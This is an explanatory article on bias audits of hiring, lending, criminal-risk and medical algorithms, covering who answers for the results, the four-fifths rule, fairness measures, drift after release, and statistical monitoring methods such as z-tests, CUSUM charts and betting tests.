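# Auditing algorithms for bias after release, and who in an organisation answers for the results

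## What a bias audit measures and who answers for the result

A bias audit checks whether an algorithm's results differ between groups of people in a way that may be unfair or unlawful. These algorithms score, rank or sort people. Employers use them to choose whom to interview, banks to choose whom to lend to, and courts to estimate who may offend again. An auditor compares the results for, say, women and men or Black and white applicants, and judges whether any gap is large enough to need explaining.

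An organisation can run a bias audit before the algorithm is used to decide about real people, or later, using the results of those decisions. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, observed that machine-learning systems (software that derives its rules from past data) are still evaluated mainly before deployment, although many of their most consequential behaviours appear only afterwards. Later audits are difficult partly because organisations have to settle who is responsible for them. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and it becomes a vendor when it sells the system to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. Within each organisation, several people have a part in the decision.

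### The life of one hiring algorithm

In this invented example, a vendor makes software that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain buys it. Real companies may divide the work differently.

An executive at the vendor commissions the product, sets its budget and picks a launch date. A product manager then decides what the score should predict. No database has a column for "good employee", so the manager chooses a stand-in, perhaps supervisors' ratings of past staff, or whether a new hire stayed for a year. If supervisors rated women lower than men for the same work, a model that predicts the ratings accurately will reproduce the difference.

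Engineers collect the data and decide which employers' records to include, how far back to go and what to do about missing entries. These records typically show how the people hired went on to perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. The engineers may also delete race and sex from the file. This does not guarantee equal results, because other entries, such as a career break or a postcode, can carry much of the same information. It also makes it harder to compare groups later.

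Engineers usually train several candidate models and keep one, and this choice may have legal consequences. In *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring software, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, noted that development may produce several comparably effective algorithms. An employer could face liability if it considered a less discriminatory one during development and failed to adopt it.

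Next, engineers test the model on records that they held back from training and, if somebody has asked for it, compare the results across groups. The vendor may hire an outside auditor at this point. The product manager then decides whether any gap between groups is acceptable, or the executive does if fixing it would delay the launch.

An employer buying a hiring tool has to rely largely on what the vendor says about it. The EEOC suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had checked if the tool selects people in any protected group at a substantially lower rate, and what standard they used. An employer that relies on a wrong answer could still be liable.

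The chain's human-resources manager now sets the threshold, the score an applicant needs to advance, but could instead have recruiters work down a ranked list. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other US federal agencies adopted in 1978, evidence that justifies using a test as a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking people by it (EEOC, 2024).

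Once the tool is in use, recruiters see the scores and follow or overrule them, and store managers make the final choice. In *Auditing algorithms*, four British regulators working together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) called this wider arrangement the "decision architecture". They wanted to know how an algorithm fits into it, as well as how the algorithm works. The 1978 guidelines made the employer responsible for keeping figures on the effects of its selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group. So the chain has the data that would reveal a gap, but the people who can change the model work for the vendor.

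### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the chain, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable result, here 50% for men and 40% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For the women, this is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A protected group shares a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. US agencies have judged whether a difference is substantial by the four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so it meets the threshold. If 39 women had advanced, the ratio would have been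 0.78, which is below it.

The impact ratio applies to a particular use of the model at a particular threshold. If the chain gets more applicants than it can interview, it might raise the cut-off so that only 20 of the men and 12 of the women advance. The women's impact ratio would then fall to 0.6, even though the model hadn't changed. The vendor's test report would still be correct about the old cut-off, but it would no longer describe what happens to applicants.

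The ratio can mislead in other ways. If five of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is also 0.6, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.8. If 50% of 100,000 men and 45% of 100,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.9, which passes easily, yet 5,000 fewer women advance. The ratio also compares only success rates. If 98% of men and 80% of women advance, the ratio is about 0.82, which passes, although women are ten times as likely to be rejected.

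Under the EEOC text of the 1978 guidelines, a smaller gap could still amount to adverse impact if it was significant in statistical and practical terms, or if the employer had discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not, if it rested on small numbers or if special recruiting had produced an unusual pool of applicants. Auditors therefore often add a significance test, which estimates how easily chance alone could produce the gap. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" provision, agencies would not usually expect an employer to examine the separate parts of a selection process that showed no adverse impact as a whole. A screening algorithm that disadvantaged women could thus escape attention if interviewers later in the process favoured them.

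The EEOC itself called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and warned that it might not accept a pass as proof that a procedure was lawful. The legal test is different and has three steps. It comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Supreme Court applied in 1971 to an employer that demanded a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of which bore much relation to doing the job. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the steps as they now stand:

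1. The person complaining must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact (the courts' usual term for adverse impact).
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

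An impact ratio is mainly relevant to the first step, and it is not enough to establish even that step, because the complainant must also link the gap to a specific practice.

The official standing of the four-fifths rule is now in doubt. In the same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Its lawyers argued that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, and that disparate-impact claims should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*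 explains that the 2–1 vote covered the four-fifths rule, but that disparate-impact liability under Title VII remains. The National Law Review had earlier reported that the projected effective date was January 2027 and that the EEOC did not expect the change to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

The June opinion "isn't a free pass" for employers to stop statistically monitoring their selection tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). A ratio of 0.8 never settled an employer's legal position, and it now has less official backing as a warning threshold.

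### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. Two other measures are meant to, and they are easiest to explain using a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

An error-rate gap is a difference between groups in how often the tool makes a given kind of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had labelled high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it had labelled low-risk. A tool is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to.

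Both properties sound like fairness, and a tool can have one without the other. Here is an invented case with 100 defendants in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 60 | 20 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 45 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
| Labelled low-risk | 40 | 80 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 10 (25%) | 20 (25%) |
| False positive rate | 15 of 45 (33%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
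| False negative rate | 10 of 55 (18%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |

The labels are perfectly calibrated: "high-risk" means a 75% chance of reoffending in both groups. But a person in group A who will not reoffend is about four times as likely to get the high-risk label as a similar person in group B. The cause is arithmetic. Write *p* for the share of a group that reoffends and *v* for the share of its high-risk people who do. Then

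false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − false negative rate).

If *v* is the same in both groups but *p* differs (here 55% against 35%), the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless the tool's high-risk labels are never wrong. Someone therefore has to choose whether to give up equal *v* or equality in at least one of the error rates.

US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to assess the risk of reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica compared its false positive rates, found them unequal by race, and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues present the dispute as a case where auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. They report that an auditing tool called AVOIR supported both sides' claims, each under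 its own definition of fairness. More data would not have ended the argument, because the two sides disagreed about which mistakes matter. An auditor who picks a measure takes a position on that question, knowingly or not.

Auditors of hiring tools often have fewer measures to choose from. The supermarket chain cannot compute a false negative rate because it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Selection rates require only a count of who applied and who advanced, which is partly why these audits use them so heavily.

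### Who carries out the audit

An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits. In a commissioned audit, the vendor or the deployer pays an outside firm to do the work. Independent auditors, such as academics, journalists or campaigners, have no contract with the organisation. Regulators can also audit, sometimes with legal powers to demand access.

The line between internal and external audits is contested. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) counted anyone in a contractual relationship with the audited organisation as an internal auditor. By this definition, commissioned audits are internal, and so are the audits by "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. This definition is also relevant to New York City's audit law for hiring tools, since employers or vendors can pay for the audits it requires. Birhane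 and colleagues accept a check by employees as an audit only if those employees, or the audit process, are separate enough from the engineering of the system. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggested that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better word than "audit" when a product team checks its own work.

More independent auditors tend to have less access to the system. In the survey of auditors by Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams can examine the model and its training data, hired third parties typically get a partial view, and outside researchers can usually only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The DRCF heard that external auditors may also face legal sanctions for scraping data from a service. It found that, outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, anyone could enter the market for paid audits without proof of quality, and there was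 little agreement on standards. The regulators wrote that an audit without agreed standards can offer advice but no assurance.

It seems best to ask who paid for an audit, what the auditor could see and who chose the measure, because readers can't learn any of this from the word "independent" on the cover.

### Why an audit is not yet accountability

Scholars of government usually define accountability more strictly than people do in everyday speech, where an organisation counts as accountable if it is open about what it does. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a company's board or, more loosely, the press and the public.

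An audit gives the forum information to judge but, as Diakopoulos put it, this does not guarantee accountability, because forums still have to understand the information and use it. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, government, law firms and consultancies, and concluded that only a subset of audits led to the results the auditors wanted, such as a redesign, a recall or a change of policy. The DRCF heard a similar complaint, that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because the people affected have no route to redress.

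In the supermarket example, suppose the auditor reports the impact ratio of 0.6 to the human-resources manager who ordered the audit. The manager can lower the cut-off, press the vendor for a different model, or file the report away without acting on it, and the auditor cannot prevent that last choice. A court could award damages and the chain's board could replace the manager, but only if they learn of the finding.

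The body that demands an account of the result still needs someone to question. The vendor can say that its model passed at the recommended threshold, and the manager can say that the model came from the vendor. The engineers can say that they predicted what the product manager asked them to predict. All of these statements may be true, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible, a difficulty that political theorists call the problem of many hands.

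## How checks before release differ from checks after it

Who can answer for a biased result depends partly on whether it is found before or after release. While a vendor is still building a hiring tool, its product manager can delay the launch or order a different model. Once a supermarket chain is using the tool, the vendor and the chain have to work together to fix the model.

A check after release becomes monitoring if someone repeats it on a schedule or runs it continuously. Checks before and after release usually differ in these ways, though organisations vary:

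| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Past records, usually with known outcomes | Live decisions, whose true outcomes may arrive late or never |
| Object tested | Usually the model alone, at a proposed threshold | The model together with its real threshold, users and applicants |
| Timing | Once per version, before launch | Once, on a schedule or continuously |
| Person in charge | A product manager or audit team at the developer | Often unsettled between developer and deployer |
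| Power to act | Delay, redesign or abandon the product | Move the threshold or stop using the tool; ask the vendor for a new model |

The missing outcomes make checks after release harder. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) noted that teams without outcomes commonly track changes in the input data instead, but that these changes do not show how the model is affected. Suppose the chain notices that more applications contain career breaks. Perhaps different people are applying, or a new web form leaves a blank field that the software reads as a break. Each cause calls for a different response, and even if the chain knew the cause, it still would not know whether the scores had become less fair.

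Most checking also focuses on the model, where developers have the most control. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. They found 58 documents on audits of how the parts of a system work together, but nearly two-thirds proposed a new approach rather than applying an existing one.

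### What testing before release covers

The basic test before release uses held-out data, the past records that engineers kept back from training. It shows how the model treats people it has not seen, provided they resemble the people in the records. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) argues that even a randomly chosen test set can give a misleading fairness result if it does not reflect the real population. Random selection makes the test set resemble the existing records, so it does not help if those records leave out the kinds of people who will apply next year.

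Engineers can calculate the group comparisons with free software such as AIF360 and Fairlearn, which also offers corrections. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a Fairlearn correction that sets different thresholds for different groups. It reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases with gaps above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases with gaps under 5 points. The five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds using held-out data. A team that applies a correction therefore needs to measure again afterwards. Each toolkit reports on one evaluation at one point in time, and somebody has to decide to run it again.

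In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed an internal audit before a system is launched. It would cover what the system is for and who might misuse it, which can't be learned from numbers alone. Employees outside the product team would carry out the audit in five stages, producing documents at each one. The paper illustrates the audit with two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

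1. Scoping: the product team supplies its requirements and the ethical principles it has agreed to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact.
2. Mapping: the auditors record who built what, interview them and draw a map of the system. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences. For the child-abuse tool, a false alarm might separate a family, and a missed case might leave a child in danger.
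3. Artifact collection: the auditors work through a checklist of the documents that should exist. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes how someone collected the data. The smile detector's datasheet revealed that about 78% of the faces belonged to people aged 45 or under.
4. Testing: the auditors try to make the system fail, using inputs chosen from the earlier list of failures. They then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
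5. Reflection: the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree a repair plan with the engineers. A design history file collects the documents, and a summary report goes to the people deciding on the launch. They might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, and cancel the child-abuse tool altogether.

The framework's main attraction is the option to cancel, but the auditors only inform that decision. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and they did not specify how close to equal the results for different groups must be. Their worked examples usefully show how an audit would proceed, but they are not evidence that companies using the framework produce less biased systems. The framework also mostly ends at the launch decision. Raji and colleagues recommended continued testing of launched products,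 and noted that makers of medical devices watch for safety problems after sale, but none of the five stages requires a team to measure the gap between groups once the product is in use.

### What a well-known engineering checklist left out

In 2017, Breck, Cai and colleagues set out 28 tests in *The ML Test Score* for judging whether a machine-learning system was ready for real use. They drew on experience at Google and divided the tests equally among data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring.

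The last model-development test covers fairness. It checks whether the team has considered "inclusion", for instance by examining whether inputs correlate with protected categories or whether predictions differ materially between groups. The seven monitoring tests cover changes in data sources, invalid inputs, mismatches between training and live data, the model's age, numerical errors, computing speed and prediction quality, but not fairness. The closest is the prediction-quality test, for which one suggested method is to compare predictions with outcomes within slices of the data. A team could choose women and men as its slices, but the test does not require this.

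A team can skip the test for inclusion and still be rated "exceptional". A test earns half a point if the team runs it by hand and documents the result, and a full point if it runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest total among the four groups of tests, and anything above 5 counts as "exceptional". A team that automated every other test would therefore score 6. Breck and colleagues were writing about reliability, though, and they included a fairness test when many engineers had not thought about fairness.

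Their interviews with 36 Google teams support this. One team working on speech said its system could not be biased because it handled only "vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had not considered this. Several other teams had no independent monitoring because they expected the engineers of a larger connected system to notice any problem. No test on the list was used by more than 80% of the teams.

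Tools for monitoring bias after release have improved. Narla describes Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a commercial service that recalculates bias measures on scheduled batches of live data and sends an alert when a result leaves an allowed range. Narla also built an open alternative that adds up small excesses over time, though it has been tested only on simulated changes. A report by the US standards agency NIST lists six categories of monitoring after release, and Vadlamani and colleagues place discriminatory outcomes in the category for large-scale impacts. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) sorted fairness research by the stage of development it addressed. They found that most of it concerned statistical modelling, and they judged deployment and monitoring to be understudied.

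### Why a pass may not last

One reason checks before and after release can give different results is distribution shift, a difference between the people or conditions a system was tested on and those it is used on. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a hospital that trains a model to predict a disease using 2019 data and adjusts it so that its error rates are equal across groups. The disease then becomes more or less common in some groups. The paper proves that some measures of fairness stay the same under this kind of change and others can drift, even if nobody changes the model.

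The arithmetic is short. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients who will get the disease and 10% of those who won't, in both groups. If *p* is the share of a group that gets the disease, then

share flagged = 0.8 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*).

When 20% of patients in both groups get the disease, the model flags 24% of each group. If that share rises to 40% in group B, the model flags 38% of group B and still 24% of group A. The error rates stay the same, so an audit based on them would still pass. But the groups are now flagged at different rates, and a flag is more likely to be correct in group B, where 84% of flagged patients get the disease, against 67% in group A. This assumes that the data on patients who get the disease follows the same pattern as before, and likewise for patients who don't. Real changes may be messier. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of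 fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, examined two medical applications and found cases where the shift was more complex than researchers often assume.

The best evidence here on how a model's fairness changes over time comes from surgery. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested them on every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. The gap between Black and white patients widened in the pneumonia model, whose accuracy fell for both groups but more for Black patients.

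While some other measures got worse, the pneumonia model's gap between the sexes in calibration (how well predicted risks match actual rates) narrowed, because the predictions for men had deteriorated. Depending on the measure, an auditor could have reported that the model was becoming less fair or more fair. The study used old records rather than following models that doctors were using, and its authors call it exploratory. It still makes a strong case against relying on one assessment, since the gaps changed over ten years of ordinary hospital data.

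The deployer can also change the result by choosing a different threshold, as with the supermarket's cut-off. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested live facial recognition software that two police forces used. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at a match threshold of 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that a scientist from the laboratory told MPs the system began to show a bias against Black people at low thresholds.

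Police also set the threshold on another system, which searches more than 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces that wanted more matches complained, and they had enough influence to get the council to reverse the decision a month later. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the previous week, despite its regular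 contact with the Home Office and police.

Staff can change the outcome without changing any settings. Suppose the supermarket's tool advances 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 1. Recruiters then overrule it and advance 15 of the rejected men and 3 of the rejected women. The totals become 55 and 43, and the ratio falls to 0.78. Deferring to the tool can also cause problems. Suppose the vendor's trial went well because recruiters reread every low-scoring application and advanced women whom the model had marked down for career breaks. Busy recruiters who trust the score will not make that correction.

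Past decisions may also distort the data for the next model. If the tool wrongly gives low scores to applicants from one town, the chain will hire few of them. Next year's training file might contain five people from that town among 1,000 employees, which is too few to reveal the mistake. Testing on held-out records from the same file won't help much, because they have the same gap.

A check passed before release can become irrelevant when the algorithm is used for a new purpose. The vendor may have tested whether the score predicts that a new hire will stay for a year, and the chain may then use it to choose trainee managers. Managing people is different from staying in a job, and nobody has compared the score's results across groups for that purpose. Raji and colleagues point out that an algorithm's risks can vary greatly with its intended use. Their model card for the smile detector warned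 against treating a smile as evidence of a good mood.

Finally, the model itself may change. Updates sometimes help. In the surgical study, Davis and colleagues also recalibrated the models whenever overall calibration deteriorated. This returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to near its original size for readmission, but did not reduce it for pneumonia. Recalibration also improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women, which undid the narrowing of the calibration gap. Men accounted for about ten times as many cases as women, so an update aimed at the whole population mostly served men. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study how many labelled examples an auditor needs to check for equal selection rates when the owner may keep updating the model, and which updates leave those rates equal.

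### When someone else updates the model

An organisation that builds on a commercial language model may not know that the provider has updated it. In November 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reported a direct test of whether a fairness audit of such a model still holds a year later. Each model played a venture-capital investor who read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and in the founder's name, which signalled gender and origin. Each model saw each of the 216 profiles 25 times per pitch.

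Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending a total of 248,400 requests to models from five providers. By the second round, providers had retired two of the four models used in the first, and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name.

GPT-4.1 received the same prompts in both years, but its pattern of preferences had changed. A joint test of nine effects gave *p* = 0.005, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if nothing had changed. The average bonus for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. Divided by the spread of the amounts, the bonus fell from 0.47 to 0.37. A repeat five weeks after the second round gave 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs seems an unlikely explanation for the fall. No single effect passed the strictest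 statistical test, so the evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for a change in any particular effect. The 2025 records also don't show which model version replied.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch and in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch in the final round, but its form could change from one model version to the next. The older DeepSeek model gave funded founders from elite universities €30,435 more than other funded founders, and its successor gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who compared only those amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk, but the gap in the chance of getting any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points.

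Facchini's study is about how long a measurement stays true. It does not claim that favouring elite universities is unfair, since education is not a protected attribute. One investment task is not enough to establish how long measurements stay true in hiring or lending, but the providers' documents suggest the problem is wider. The providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and none of their contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months and gave three for a model in the study. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor while keeping the old name.

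Facchini recommends a new audit after any of three events:

- the provider announces that it will retire the model;
- the provider announces that it will redirect requests to another model;
- the model's "fingerprint" changes (an identifier that can show a change in the system behind the replies).

These triggers are sensible, but they would not necessarily have caught the change in GPT-4.1. OpenAI announced the model's retirement a month after Facchini had measured the new pattern, and the study did not record fingerprints. Organisations would also need regular checks, as Facchini advises. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers has an easier task, because it decides when the model changes.

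### The case for checking early

Checks before release are still worthwhile because later checks need results from real use. A later check can limit harm, but by the time it finds that a job applicant was rejected because of bias, that person has already lost the interview. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, warn that remedies may then be slow and that the harm can spread in the meantime.

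Early findings are also easier to act on. Before launch, the vendor can still change what the score predicts or collect better data. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teams have to correct a live system too quickly to fully retrain the model. Breck and colleagues describe a similar problem with canary releases, where engineers first give a new model a small share of real traffic. Canary releases catch many faults, but usually long after the engineering decisions that caused them.

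The American lender Upstart shows how slow it can be to fix a model after release. In 2020 it agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax investigate its lending model. According to Black and colleagues, the investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. They then searched for a less discriminatory model by testing many combinations of inputs. They found a candidate that performed somewhat worse, but the search took so long that Upstart had updated its model before they finished. If Upstart had compared the same candidates during development, it could have chosen between them before anyone applied for a loan.

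When a team checks a model before release, it can also decide how to act on the results of later checks. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model that hospitals temporarily switched off after its alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. That was a failure of overall performance. For fairness, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists whether and when a change should lead a hospital to pause a tool among the questions researchers and policymakers still need to resolve. Breck and colleagues ask teams to set a limit for prediction quality and to alert a responder when the system crosses it. A team could do the same for a gap between groups, but it would have to choose the limit, name the responder and give that person the authority to stop the system.

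## How to measure bias in a system already in use

Before a team can set a limit for the gap between groups, it has to tell a real gap from one due to chance. In the supermarket example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced. Another 200 similar applicants would have given slightly different numbers, even with the same tool and threshold.

### Could chance explain the gap?

The usual check is the two-proportion z-test. It starts from the assumption that the tool advances both groups at the same underlying rate, and measures how surprising the observed gap would then be. Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas* gives the steps:

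1. Combine the groups to estimate the common rate. Here 90 of 200 people advanced, so *p* = 0.45.
2. Calculate the standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce: √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)) = √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.070.
3. Divide the observed gap by the standard error: *z* = 0.10 / 0.070 = 1.4.

If the underlying rates are equal, *z* falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, and auditors conventionally treat such a result as significant. A *z* of 1.4 is not significant by this standard, since chance would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. If 200 of 400 men and 160 of 400 women had advanced, the impact ratio would still be 0.8, but the standard error would be 0.035 and *z* would be 2.8. Chance would produce a gap at least that large only 0.45% of the time.

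The test needs at least ten successes and ten failures in each group, and the groups have to be independent (Penn State). The smaller sample does not show that the tool is fair, because its result is compatible with both no gap and a very large one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from women being 4 points ahead to 24 points behind. With 400 people in each group, the interval runs from 3 to 17 points behind.

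An auditor can work out beforehand how many people a check needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% level, the number per group is roughly

*n* = 7.8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / gap².

For rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives about 385 people per group. With only 100 per group, the chain would have about a 29% chance of detecting the gap. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 takes about four times as many people, or 1,560 per group. The chain could combine applicants for different jobs to reach these numbers, but doing so can hide a gap or create one.

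Small groups make bias hardest to measure when an auditor looks at combinations of traits, such as older Black women. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes stating the smallest gap that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. This marks out a "no-power zone" where the data cannot settle whether a gap exists. In Narla's tests on records from the COMPAS reoffending tool, one model appeared to have an error-rate gap of 1.0, the largest possible, but the test records included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 0.296.

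With very large samples, by contrast, even small gaps can be statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each group, rates of 50% and 49.5% differ significantly, although few people would call that gap important. The team therefore has to decide how large a gap matters, as well as test whether it is real.

### The cost of looking every month

Suppose the tool is perfectly fair and the chain tests each month's new applicants at the 5% level. Each test then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the chain instead tests all the data collected so far each month, this chance is lower but still well above 5%.

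The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.42% for each of the twelve. This works, but it makes real gaps harder to find. The gap between the 400 men and 400 women, which chance would produce 0.45% of the time, would no longer count as significant. The chain would also have to fix the number of tests in advance, but monitoring normally has no planned end.

### A CUSUM monitor

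Manufacturers have a long-established way of watching for small, lasting changes, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. iTeh's *Control charts*, which describes an international standard on the method, gives the principle: subtract a target from each observation and add up the differences. For a gap between groups, the rule is

new total = old total + gap − target − slack, or zero if that is negative.

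The slack is a small allowance that stops trivial excesses from adding up, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Narla set the target at 10 percentage points, the slack at 1 and the limit at 10. Here is how a monitor with those settings would work over seven invented months at a chain with several thousand applicants a month:

| Month | Gap (points) | Gap − 11 | Running total |
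|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | +3 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | +3 | 6 |
| 6 | 13 | +2 | 8 |
| 7 | 14 | +3 | 11: alarm |

The gap never exceeded 14 points, so an alert for any single month above 15 would have missed the problem. An alert for any month above 10 would have gone off in month 2, when the excess might have been temporary.

The settings have to suit the amount of noise in the data. If only 100 men and 100 women applied to the chain each month, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 7 points. With Narla's settings, the monitor would then raise an alarm after roughly nine months on average, even if the true gap stayed at exactly 10 points. A common textbook choice is a slack of half a standard deviation and a limit of five standard deviations. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a monitor with these settings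 takes 465 readings on average to raise a false alarm, or nearly 39 years of monthly checks. But for the smaller chain, these settings mean a slack of 3.5 points and a limit of 35, so if the true gap rose to 17 points, the total would grow by about 3.5 points a month and the alarm would take around ten months.

Narla applied a correction meant to equalise selection rates, then tried the monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset. In a simulation, each gap in selection rates drifted 60% of the way back towards its original size. Nine combinations triggered an alarm within two readings, because the correction had never brought the gap below 10 points. Five triggered an alarm seven or eight readings into the drift, and seven never did. In one of those seven, the gap peaked near 13 points but didn't stay high long enough to trigger an alarm. The nine early alarms may be the most useful result,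 because some of those models had improved enough that auditors at launch might have recorded the correction as a success.

### Testing by betting

A CUSUM monitor will eventually raise false alarms, and its settings control only how often. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that limits the chance of ever raising one.

They ask the reader to imagine a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1. In each round the auditor takes one man and one woman, and the sceptic stakes part of the wealth on the difference between their results. If the stake is *λ*, wealth is multiplied by

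1 + *λ* × (man's result − woman's result),

where a result is 1 for advancing and 0 for rejection. With *λ* = 0.2, wealth grows by 20% when only the man advances, falls by 20% when only the woman does, and otherwise stays the same. The sceptic has to choose *λ* before seeing the results.

If both groups advance at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely and the sceptic's expected wealth stays at 1. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of wealth ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. An auditor who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20. The 5% limit holds however often the auditor looks and whenever the auditor stops.

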